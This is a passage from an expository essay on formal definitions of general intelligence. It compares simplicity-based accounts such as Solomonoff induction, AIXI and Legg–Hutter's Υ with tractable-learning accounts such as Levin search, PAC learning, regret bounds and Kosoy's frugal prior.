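A stricter standard, which requires a predictor to learn every computable sequence eventually, would exclude every predictor that anyone could build. For any computable predictor, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by running the predictor and always outputting the bit to which it assigns the lower probability.

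Some claims about simplicity are still meaningful despite this objection. A researcher can name a compression program in advance and test whether a learner prefers hypotheses that the program can shorten. A positive result would apply only to that kind of simplicity, and Sterkenburg thinks the useful next step is to ask which data suit that bias.

### Should simple environments count for more?

Agreeing on a language would not settle whether short programs deserve the most weight. Hibbard observes that programs play different roles in Solomonoff induction and in Υ. Solomonoff induction uses them as hypotheses, and there is a traditional case for preferring short hypotheses. Υ uses them as the environments in which an agent is tested. Longer programs can produce harder tests, so arguably they should get more weight.

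Weights can't keep rising with program length, because the weights on an infinite list must eventually shrink towards zero if their total is finite. Hibbard also acknowledges that one may want to weight environments by how often they occur, and that short programs occur more often in random bits. A long program is not always a hard test either, as Legg and Hutter show with an intricate environment whose rewards are constant. Still, the mathematics allows a test to give most of its weight to programs of moderate length.

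Hibbard proposes setting a minimum and a maximum program length and writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. He chooses such a language because its short programs tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, much as the physical world does. In effect, he gives up on a neutral language and picks one that resembles the world people live in.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but object to the appeal to Occam's razor itself. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Learning theory's arguments for simplicity don't provide one, because they don't depend on the truth being simple. Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should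 settle on one hypothesis when several fit. This second objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which keeps every hypothesis that fits, but their objection to giving simpler hypotheses more weight still does.

Two criteria from decision theory compare agents without using weights. Under maximin, the better agent is the one with the higher worst-case reward. Under minimax regret, it is the one whose largest regret is smaller. In the toy example, the specialist's lowest reward is 0.5 and the generalist's is 0.1. The best policy for each environment earns 1.0, so the two agents' largest regrets are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The specialist wins by both criteria, although it lost under the original simplicity weights.

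However, these criteria cannot distinguish between agents when applied to all computable environments. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent has the same worst case. Others reward only an arbitrary sequence of button presses, which can be any length, so every agent's regret comes arbitrarily close to the maximum in some environment. To use either criterion, one must first narrow the set of environments. Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies mainly in narrowing the set realistically, but they admit that "realistic" is vague. Dropping the weights therefore replaces the problem of choosing weights with that of choosing environments.

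### Computers with short translations

Perhaps the troublesome universal computers are less natural than others. A computer might count as natural if short translators can convert programs between it and a standard computer. This definition excludes the computer that scrambles actions, because running a standard program on it takes an extra bit for every round of interaction.

Requiring short translators in both directions doesn't exclude every dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on the dogmatic computer takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard computer, the favoured policy and ε. Both translators can therefore be short if the policy is simple, such as "always press left".

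Rankings can change even more easily. If each description length in the toy example changes by one bit, from 4, 6 and 12 bits to 5, 5 and 11, the specialist leads by 0.035 to 0.031. The example has only three environments, and a larger gap between agents would take larger changes to reverse. But even if the translators are limited to c bits, one environment's weight can rise by a factor of 2^c while another's falls by the same factor.

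The choice of standard computer also needs a justification. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting universal computers simulate each other at random, with a simulation being more likely if it needed a shorter translation program. Stable long-run frequencies could have served as neutral weights on the computers, but Leike and Hutter report that none exist.

### Simplicity relative to available information

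Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for a neutral computer. They propose measuring the length of a program on a computer that can look up everything the observer already has, such as software, books and past data. They call this stored information q, and they call the computer and q together the observer's information vantage point. In their example, a pointer to *Hamlet* could be the full text, a compressed file or a download command, but the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play.

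A program is simple in this sense if it is easy to specify given what the observer already knows. If the observer knows of a better-suited computer, q will contain a translator for it, and a program can use the translator by giving its address. Using the wrong computer is then mostly not a concern for that observer.

Let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and let p be the complete code of a rival predictor, including any data stored in it. Both lose points on the same scale as before. On any data x, the theorem states that

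loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I^q(p : x) + a constant.

The term I^q(p : x) is the information that p holds about x beyond what is in q. Ebtekar and colleagues define it as how many fewer points M^q would lose on x if it could also read p. The proof uses a Solomonoff predictor that can read both p and q. This predictor can run the rival's code, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival does. The rival's lead over M^q can therefore exceed I^q(p : x) by at most that constant.

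Suppose x is the record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. M^q will probably lose about 1,000 points, one for each toss, and a rival with the results already in its code loses none. The rival's lead of about 1,000 points matches the roughly 1,000 bits of information about x in its code. Suppose another rival's code contains a million random digits unrelated to the tosses. A bound based on code length would allow this rival a lead of millions of points, whereas the new bound allows it almost none.

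A companion theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better predictor. A program of r bits that writes predictors produces, on average, at most about r bits of information about x, even if it uses random numbers. So nobody could have written the winning coin predictor before the tosses, except by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative will do much better than M^q, given unlimited computing time, but they don't promise that M^q will predict well.

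This answer works well for someone who wants to know how to predict from their own position. As a definition of generality, it still depends on a standpoint, though it makes that dependence explicit. Anyone who classifies a neural network this way must decide what to include in q. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the learned weights for a trained one. The same network could be close to the ideal under one choice of q and far from it under another.

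The theorem also covers only prediction. It bounds the loss on data that arrive, whereas a dogmatic agent misses rewards it never sees. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, and putting more information into q doesn't by itself rule out a dogmatic prior.

The guarantee for predictors is therefore close to absolute, because it holds on every universal computer up to a constant, whereas agents can only be ranked relative to a particular computer. A value of Υ means little unless the computer that set the weights is specified. If one agent outscored another on many commonly used programming languages, that would be evidence in its favour, but only for people who accept those languages as a fair sample.

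## Can a limit on computing time make the simplicity account usable?

Choosing a universal computer defines Solomonoff's prior, but no program can calculate the prior's predictions. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. For any computable predictor, there is a program that outputs the opposite of each of its predictions, and the predictor never learns that program's output.

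The trouble comes from programs that are slow to answer. After seeing 1, 1, the toy predictor with four programs gave a probability of 8/11 to another 1. Now add a 2-bit program, with a weight of 1/4, that printed 1, 1 and has been running since then without printing anything else. The probability of another 1 is 8/9 if this program prints a 1 next, and 8/27 if it prints a 0. One can always wait longer, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. A machine can therefore keep improving its estimate of the prior, but it can never determine how far off the estimate still is.

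Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) note in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff himself saw this problem in 1964 and suggested limiting the programs' running time. Later authors have tried several kinds of limit. It is fairly easy to make the predictor computable but much harder to make it fast.

### Searching through all programs

In the 1970s Leonid Levin found a way to search through all programs without getting stuck on the slow ones. The method, called Levin search, works on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a proof or writing code that passes a set of tests. It runs every program at once and gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the search checks it and stops if it is correct.

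A solver that has ℓ bits and needs T steps will have had its T steps by the time the whole search has taken 2^ℓ · T. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the guarantee as

T_U(x) ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T_A(x),

where T_U(x) is the time the search takes on problem x, and T_A(x) is the time that a solver A takes. The inequality holds for every possible solver, including ones that nobody has discovered.

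The factor 2^ℓ can make a computable method infeasible. Suppose the best solver takes a millionth of a second to run. If it is 20 bits long, the factor is about a million and the search takes about a second. If it is 100 bits long, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30 and the search takes 40 million billion years, nearly three million times the age of the universe. At 8 bits per character, 100 bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text.

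Even so, Levin search is tractable in a technical sense. It is slower than a given solver by a factor that is the same for every problem x, so if the solver's time grows polynomially with the size of x, the search's time does too. The search is intractable only if the solver's length counts as part of the problem's size. A definition of general intelligence should probably count it, because a general learner has to find many programs and can't treat the length of each one as a constant.

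### Charging programs for their running time

Levin also proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) define it in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* as the smallest possible value of ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is the length of a program that prints the object and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time or adding one bit to the program raises this sum by one, and either change doubles the time that Levin search needs. Even a trillion steps add only about 40 bits, as much as five characters of text would add to the program's length.

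Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, builds a similar penalty for computing time into a predictor's weights. As with Solomonoff's prior, one imagines tossing a coin for each bit of a program, but each further bit also halves the time the program may run. Each bit therefore lowers the program's weight twice, and a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t. The table compares two programs that print the same data.

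| Program | Length | Steps | Solomonoff weight | Levin complexity | Speed prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 10 bits | 2^40 | 2^(−10) | 50 | 2^(−60) |
| Longer and fast | 20 bits | 2^10 | 2^(−20) | 30 | 2^(−50) |

Solomonoff's prior favours the short program by 1,024 to 1, and the speed prior favours the fast one by the same margin.

A computer can calculate the speed prior to any desired accuracy. All programs that take more than T steps have a combined weight of at most about 1/T, so the calculation can stop once the remainder is too small to matter. But the calculation cannot be fast. If an ℓ-bit program prints a sequence in t steps, the speed prior loses at most about 2ℓ + log₂ t points on it, on the earlier scale where assigning probability 1/2 to the correct bit loses one point. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, the contrary program that always prints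 the less likely bit would too, and the predictor's loss on that program's output would grow at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. Yet the predictor loses at least one point on every bit of that output, so it can't run in polynomial time.

Hutter's AIXI-tl puts the limit on agents instead of hypotheses. It considers every agent program of at most l bits and runs each one for up to t steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Hutter admits only programs with a proof of limited length that they never overestimate this reward. AIXI-tl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, so by AIXI's standard it does at least as well as any admitted program.

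This takes about 2^l · t steps per action, plus a long search for the proofs at the start. If t is a million and l is 20, each action takes about a trillion steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. If l is 100, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need 40 billion years for each action.

### Why finding short, fast programs is hard

These methods are slow because they try every program. A faster predictor would have to detect that data have a short description without checking every program. The time-bounded description length K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because one can run every program up to a certain length for t steps and see which print x. That takes exponential time, and whether a much faster method exists depends on whether secure encryption is possible.

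No fast program can calculate K^t if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns 128 random bits into a million. The seed and the generator's code describe the output in perhaps a few thousand bits, whereas a million real coin tosses almost certainly need about a million. A fast program for K^t could therefore distinguish the two and break the generator.

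This argument shows only that K^t is hard to calculate for some strings. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) prove that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on a noticeable share of all strings. The share may be small, such as one in a thousand for strings of 1,000 bits, but it can't shrink faster than the inverse of some polynomial in the length. A similar link holds without the time limit on descriptions. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random source produces strings that are hard, on average, to compress almost to their ordinary description length K.

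### Efficient prediction on one condition

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prediction is efficient if a fast randomised algorithm can estimate description length. For every string x, the estimate must lie between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a small multiple of the logarithm of x's length. Such an algorithm exists exactly when a fast algorithm can compute K^t correctly for most random strings and give up on the rest, without ever giving a wrong answer.

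Under that condition, one predictor works for every source that a randomised program of s bits can run in t steps. If the source prints at least about s/(ε²δ) strings, then at a randomly chosen point in the sequence the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 1,000-bit program, with ε and δ both 0.1, this is about a million strings, ignoring a constant factor. The data needed grows in proportion to the length of the source's program, much as in Solomonoff's own theorem.

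Earlier work showed that if one-way functions don't exist, a predictor can succeed for most randomly chosen source programs, though it may fail for particular ones. The 2025 predictor succeeds for all source programs, but it requires a stronger assumption.

The difficulty in the proof is computational depth, which is roughly how much shorter a string's description can be without a time limit. An existing method for sampling the next string takes time exponential in the depth of the past data, and a source of s bits can produce data with a depth of around s. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore divide the past into two parts. The distant past becomes "advice", which candidate programs can read without adding to their length, and the predictor only has to continue a short recent stretch. The total depth of the sequence stays at around s however long it runs, so most stretches of a long sequence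 add little depth, and prediction is fast at most points.

The running time in the 2025 theorem is "efficient" only in the sense that it is polynomial in t^(1/δ), which can be very large. If δ is 0.1 and t is a million, which allows the source one step per string, t^(1/δ) is 10^60. Goldberg and colleagues report a 2026 version whose running time is also polynomial in 1/δ, but its known data requirement is about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) strings of n bits each, or n² × 10^14 in the same example. Whether one predictor can have both the 2025 theorem's smaller data requirement and the 2026 version's better running time is an open problem.

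There is probably no fast way to estimate K^t, because one would make it possible to reverse every candidate one-way function and so break the encryption that depends on them. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is itself an open problem.

Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks, each no harder than the one before. The hardest is to predict any sequence that a short, fast program generates. The easiest is to do slightly better than chance at labelling new examples when an efficient random process has chosen both the examples and the rule. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do even the easiest task for all such processes. Cryptographers can then build pseudorandom functions, which no fast program can tell apart from a table filled in by coin tosses. No learner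 can beat chance on unseen entries of a truly random table, so a fast learner that beat chance on a pseudorandom function would tell the two apart. Some rules therefore have short, fast programs that no fast learner can find.

Igor Oliveira proved in 2019, without any assumption about cryptography, that no fast randomised algorithm can calculate a version of Levin's complexity that allows randomised programs. If one existed, it would yield a fast learner for everything that small logic circuits can compute. By an earlier theorem, such a learner implies that some problem solvable in exponential time has no small circuits. But the algorithm would also provide small circuits for that problem, which is a contradiction. The question is still open for Levin's original measure.

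Goldberg and colleagues point out that the hardness results are consistent with the success of machine learning in practice. The results concern learners with guarantees for every small circuit or every efficient source, and many learners for narrower classes are fast.

### Learning as a way to shorten the search

Achille and Soatto instead treat learning as a way to save time. On problems with checkable solutions, a universal search is perfectly accurate without training because it tries candidates until one passes, so experience can improve only its speed. They credit the idea to Solomonoff, who observed that solving past problems yields reusable parts that allow a new solver to be described more briefly. A shorter description makes the search faster.

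Their theorem puts the largest possible saving from training data D at

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where h is the solution and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which access to the data shortens its description. Suppose a solver takes 100 bits to describe from scratch, but only 20 bits given a library of earlier programs. The data are then worth 80 bits, and the search becomes 2^80 times faster. In the example with the microsecond solver, it falls from 40 million billion years to about a second.

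A second theorem goes against the usual case for simplicity. The logarithm of the speed-up from training can't exceed the description length of the process that generates the problems. If that process has a 50-bit description, training can speed up the search by at most a factor of 2^50, because there are only 50 bits to learn about it. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning is most useful when the world is complex. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, which limits prediction errors and ignores computing time. Together, the theorems imply that a short description of the world can help a predictor but leave a problem solver with little to gain from experience.

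The formula has no term for the time needed to extract useful information from the training data. Suppose the data contain an encrypted solver and the public key used to encrypt it. A short program can recover the solver by trying every possible private key, so by this measure the data hold nearly all the information in the solver. But training would have to include that search, which would take impractically long. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how much experience could save than about how much a realistic learner will save.

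Achille and Soatto argue that accuracy is a poor measure of intelligence when a system has unlimited time and resources, because it could pass every test by brute force. They compare such systems to "savants" that succeed without insight. They would instead measure how much a system reduces its errors per unit of time or computation.

### Which systems change class

Counting computing time changes how several of the systems above are classified. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are general if time is unlimited, but any finite limit excludes them. Levin search and AIXI-tl meet a definition that requires only computability, but fail one that also counts the factor of 2^ℓ in their running time. Legg and Hutter's simplest learner, which keeps a table of the best action so far after each observation, needs little computing time and is not penalized.

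A limit on computing time also allows the agent that looks up AIXI's actions in an enormous table, because finding an entry is quick. Excluding that agent requires a limit on program size as well, such as the l in AIXI-tl.

Training can also move a system from one class to another. An untrained Levin search is useless for finding a 100-bit solver, but the same search with the right library finds one in a second. The library helps only with problems whose solvers use its parts, so the trained system is general relative to its past experience. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly measured simplicity relative to what an observer already knows.

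Levin's complexity and the speed prior are still recognisably simplicity measures. They rank hypotheses by length, with a penalty for computing time, and they still depend on the choice of computer, which now affects speed as well as length. They specify which hypotheses a learner should prefer, but a learner that follows them exactly is still too slow to use.

A time limit on the learner has a larger effect. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every sequence that a short, fast program generates, so the learner needs a narrower hypothesis class. It may still give more weight to shorter descriptions within that class, as in Vanessa Kosoy's proposed frugal prior, but its guarantee of good performance then comes from the choice of class. This approach combines the simplicity and tractability accounts. If K^t were easy to estimate, one efficient predictor could satisfy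 both accounts on all of these sequences without this compromise.

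## How can generality be defined by tractable learning?

The tractability account grew out of learning theory, in which data and computing time are basic considerations. In the 1980s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out to define learning as precisely as Turing had defined computation. In *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) argues that Turing's mathematical definition made modern computing possible, whereas an informal standard such as the Turing test gives researchers little guidance. Valiant's definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires a learner to classify new cases with a small error rate after a limited number of steps and interactions with the world. These limits matter because an organism that needed longer might die before it had learned anything.

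Valiant wants the learner's expertise to come from its environment and not from its designer, which fits Chollet's view of where the credit belongs.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a learner sees m mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous. The mushrooms are drawn independently from one unknown source, and an unknown rule in the hypothesis class H determines their labels. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new mushroom from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a hypothesis with error at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample.

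A class is efficiently PAC learnable if one learner can do this for every rule in the class and every source, and the number of examples and the computing time it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

For a finite class, it is easy to work out how many examples are enough. A hypothesis with an error above ε agrees with any one example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is below |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

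m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any hypothesis in H that fits the data will probably be accurate enough. For 2^100 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 69, so if H contains the rules that programs of a given length can express, each extra bit of length requires 69 more examples.

But a learner that needs few examples may still need a lot of computing. Testing all 2^100 hypotheses at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Whether a faster method exists depends on the class of hypotheses. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches and lights up when an odd number of certain switches are on. There are 2^100 possible sets of relevant switches, but each example gives a simple equation, and solving 7,400 such equations takes fewer than a hundred million steps. There are also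 at most 2^100 pseudorandom functions with a 100-bit key, so 7,400 examples are again enough in principle. If one-way functions exist, however, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on such functions once the keys are long enough.

PAC learning guarantees nothing if the source of examples changes. Valiant accepts this because no method of induction is safe against a sudden change in the world. But it is a serious limitation for a definition of generality, since general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar problems. One remedy is to let the examples arrive in any order from any source and count the learner's mistakes. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses makes at most 100 mistakes with 2^100 hypotheses, by the same halving argument as for Solomonoff's predictor. This method also takes far too long if it checks the hypotheses one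 by one.

### Regret

An agent's actions affect what it sees and what it can earn later, so counting wrong labels is no longer enough. Learning theorists use regret instead. Over T rounds in environment μ, a learner's regret is

(expected total reward of the best policy for μ) − (expected total reward of the learner).

A class of environments is learnable in this sense if some learner's regret, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows in every environment in the class. The best policy is chosen with μ already known, so regret measures how much worse the learner does because it has to learn about μ.

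In the earlier example with two buttons, the left button always gives 0.4, and the right one gives either always 0 or always 1. A learner that tries the right button once and then sticks with the better one has a regret of at most 0.4, however long it plays. An agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from ever pressing the right button loses 0.6 per round if that button gives 1, so its regret grows forever, even though its choice is optimal according to its own beliefs.

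Efficient learners with good regret bounds exist for small Markov decision processes. These are environments with a set of states, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. One example is a board game against an opponent who follows a fixed rule, where each position is a state. The learner needs more time and data when there are more states and when it takes longer to get from one state to another.

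### Kosoy's criticisms of AIXI

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) takes AIXI as the starting point for a theory of agents and lists the problems a better theory would have to fix. The most obvious is that even time-limited versions of AIXI are usually intractable. Learners for small Markov decision processes are tractable, but they usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and their hypotheses are too crude to describe the real world.

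Another problem is that AIXI is defined to be optimal only on average over all the environments in its prior. People live in one particular world, and a good average doesn't show that an agent would do well in it. Kosoy therefore asks for a guarantee that holds separately in each environment, such as a regret bound. On her view, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact.

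No agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments, because some contain traps, which are actions that cannot be undone. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a permanently high reward and action B to a permanently low one, and in the second the rewards are swapped. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round. Over T rounds, an agent that chooses A with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. More experience cannot reduce this regret, because the first choice determines all later rewards.

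BayesExp, the exploring agent described by Leike and Hutter, does not escape this result, even though its average loss shrinks to zero in every computable environment. That loss is measured against the best policy from the agent's current position. If the agent has fallen into a trap where no policy can do better, it counts as performing perfectly. Regret is measured from the start, so it includes the reward lost by falling into the trap.

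Traps also make planning harder. Kosoy notes that finding even an approximately best plan under a prior becomes NP-hard, at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is true even if the prior contains only a few deterministic environments with few states.

A further criticism is that the true world may be outside the agent's hypothesis class. A feasible agent can use only hypotheses that it has time to simulate, and the world contains things that take more computing than the agent can do, including other agents like itself. In ordinary classification, theorists can handle this problem fairly well by comparing the learner with the best hypothesis in its class instead of with the truth, but the learner then needs more data. To come within 0.01 of the best of 2^100 hypotheses, the standard bound is 7,400 examples if the truth is in the class and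 about 1.5 million if it may not be. The corresponding theory for agents is much less developed.

One proposed solution is to use reflective oracles, which let idealised agents include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy objects that many reflective oracles exist and the method works only if all the agents use the same one, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

### The frugal prior

Kosoy's main proposal for replacing the Solomonoff prior is a frugal universal prior. It should give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions and contain hypotheses rich enough to model the real world. For each hypothesis, an agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the agent's history and of the hypothesis. If there are no traps, an efficient learner should have a good regret bound. The bound can't depend on description length alone, since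 an environment with a short description may require the agent to guess a password.

Nobody has yet found such a prior. Kosoy thinks it is plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train large language models, already learn according to something like it. If so, researchers could find the prior by studying why those algorithms work.

The other approach is to construct the prior from a suitable language. A hundred objects with ten states each have 10^100 joint states, far too many to list, but a description that deals with each object separately needs only a hundred short parts. Kosoy calls a language compositional if it builds large hypotheses from small parts like this. Ordinary programming languages are compositional too, but their programs can run for any length of time. She suspects that a time limit works badly because it is unrelated to how the parts fit together.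 In a better language, the rules for combining parts would themselves keep planning and learning fast.

One candidate language has two such rules. One places non-interacting processes side by side, and the other arranges processes on different timescales in a hierarchy. An agent that knows its environment's description in this language can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length. In 2023, Kosoy still listed regret bounds for learning an unknown environment as future work.

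### Partial hypotheses and metacognitive agents

Kosoy deals with worlds outside the hypothesis class by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For the earlier sequence, in which each bit at an odd position is unpredictable and the next bit repeats it, a partial hypothesis can specify the repetitions and leave the odd bits unspecified. An agent using this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, plans for the worst case that its hypothesis allows. If the partial hypothesis is true, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the hypothesis guarantees, even if the rest of the world is uncomputable. Kosoy announced a further development of the theory, infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, in April 2025.

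Kosoy proposes handling traps with a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and observe their outputs as well as act in the outside world. It learns about computations much as other agents learn about their surroundings. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment freely with programs even when it can't do so with the world. She hopes the agent could then use what it had learned to approximate the best plan under its prior, and perhaps to improve its own learning method.

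Automata, simple machines with a finite number of internal states, are a possible starting point. Existing algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can test it on chosen inputs and receive a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. The number of tests and guesses grows polynomially with the number of states. A general theory of metacognitive agents would need similar results for much richer classes of programs.

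Even a perfect metacognitive agent couldn't tell which of the two trap environments it was in, so it could calculate the best bet and still lose. Kosoy also suggests starting with some actions that are known to be safe and using them to discover others. The agent would be judged against the best policy that uses only actions whose safety it could have discovered. This avoids demanding the impossible, but it doesn't penalize a cautious agent for missing rewards that it could have reached only by taking a risk.

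### Predicting repetitive sequences

The most complete results so far concern prediction without actions. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looks for predictors that run efficiently, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and become almost perfect on rich classes of sequences. In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) observes that many existing methods meet two of these requirements but few meet all three. Solomonoff induction isn't efficient. Deep learning is efficient and seems to work on a wide range of data, but it lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes. Many statistical methods have such limits, but the only deterministic sequences they can learn are very simple ones, such as periodic sequences.

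In the first paper, the complexity of a sequence is the size of the smallest set of rules that builds it by joining shorter pieces. The Fibonacci word, for example, starts with the pieces 0 and 01, and each later piece joins the previous two, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Thirty rules, each joining two symbols or pieces, produce a sequence of more than two million bits.

Kosoy's predictor divides the past into chunks, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. It predicts the symbol that most often followed earlier occurrences of the current chunk. Suppose the data so far are 0100101, and the last 1 has just started a new chunk. Both earlier 1s were followed by 0, so the predictor predicts 0, which is correct. The current chunk is now 10, which was followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the two are tied. The next symbol is 0, so the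 next prediction uses only the earlier 10 that was followed by 0.

Each mistake within a chunk eliminates at least half of the voters. In a sequence of n symbols and m chunks, the predictor therefore makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes. The first two million or so bits of the Fibonacci word have about 31 chunks, so the predictor makes fewer than 700 mistakes on them. It stores only the chunks, which take up well under a kilobyte here. Its computing time per symbol is polynomial in the size of what it stores.

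Kosoy's second paper extends the method to copying between evenly spaced positions. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…, the bit at position t (counting from 0) is 1 if t has an odd number of 1s in binary. Five facts determine the whole sequence: position 0 holds 0, position 1 holds 1, position 2t copies position t, position 4t + 1 copies position 2t + 1, and position 4t + 3 copies position t. The number of such facts needed to determine a sequence is its arithmetic repetition complexity.

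In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) finds a faster predictor for a narrower class of sequences, those built by interleaving shorter sequences in a few permitted ways. The construction has layers, and each sequence in one layer interleaves single symbols or sequences from the next. A sequence's complexity is the number of sequences in the widest layer of the construction that minimizes this number.

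| What the complexity m measures | Limit on mistakes over n symbols | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks copied from earlier | proportional to m log n | small when m is small |
| Copying between evenly spaced positions | proportional to m log n | no useful limit known |
| Sequences in the widest layer of interleaving | nearly proportional to m | small when m is small |

Kosoy describes such complexity measures as candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity. The results show that a learner can prefer short descriptions, have a proven guarantee and still be fast. But they are far from the frugal prior that Kosoy wants, because the sequences contain no randomness and the predictor takes no actions. If a tenth of the bits in the Fibonacci word were flipped at random, the number of chunks would grow almost in proportion to the word's length, and the bound on mistakes would be nearly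 useless.

### An explicit definition

The following working definition is new. It combines the requirements of Valiant and Kosoy, but neither of them states it. Let C be a class of environments, each with a size s(μ), such as the length of its description in a compositional language. A learner L is tractably general over C if there is a single polynomial p such that, for every environment μ in C and every ε and δ above zero,

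N(L, μ, ε, δ) ≤ p(s(μ), 1/ε, 1/δ).

N is the number of rounds plus the number of computing steps that L uses before its average regret per round falls to ε and stays there, with probability at least 1 − δ. Under the tractability account, L is generally intelligent if this holds for a wide class C.

Like Legg and Hutter's score, this is an outcome criterion, since it sets no condition on which hypotheses the learner prefers. But it counts computing time, and it doesn't average over environments, so success in one cannot make up for failure in another. If C contains environments of unlimited size, the criterion also excludes the agent that looks up AIXI's first m actions in a table, because some of those environments take more than m rounds to learn.

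By the same reasoning, the definition excludes every physical device, since each has limited memory. It can classify an algorithm that could run on ever larger computers. But to classify a particular brain or trained network, someone has to set a maximum size for the environments and replace the polynomial with a fixed budget of time and data.

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer for each class, whereas Legg and Hutter's Υ gives every agent a number. No published formula seems to score agents under the tractability account, as Υ does under the simplicity account. The obvious candidate is Υ with its weights replaced by those of the frugal prior, but that prior doesn't yet exist. The sum would also need a limit on the agent's computing time, because a frugal prior ensures that an efficient agent can do well but doesn't prevent a slow one from doing equally well.

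Kosoy has proposed a different score, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). A policy scores high if it would be close to optimal under some goal and prior, minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe them. The penalty keeps a policy from scoring high merely because someone invents the goal of behaving exactly like it. Changing the universal computer used to count the bits changes the score by at most a constant.

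ADAM measures how strongly a system resembles an agent with a goal, not how many environments it can handle. Its current form uses Solomonoff's prior and ignores computing time. Kosoy calls this version a toy model in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and says a more realistic one should use the frugal prior.

### What counts as a wide class?

The main weakness of the account is that "wide" has no agreed measure. The number of hypotheses is not a good measure, since a class of 2^100 rules for a lamp with switches covers only one narrow kind of problem. The sizes s(μ) also depend on the chosen language. For example, Kosoy's simplest measure counts the states of an automaton that reads the digits of a position and outputs the symbol at that position. This count can change greatly with the number base, and most real problems have no natural base.

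In prediction, every class of sequences that an efficient learner can handle is part of a larger class that another efficient learner can handle. There is therefore no largest class that we could use to define generality without measuring width. To see why, take any efficient predictor and consider the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. A new predictor can predict that sequence until the data depart from it, and then switch to the old predictor. The new predictor learns the contrary sequence and makes at most one extra mistake on everything the old one could learn. It needs somewhat more computing time, but still only polynomial time.

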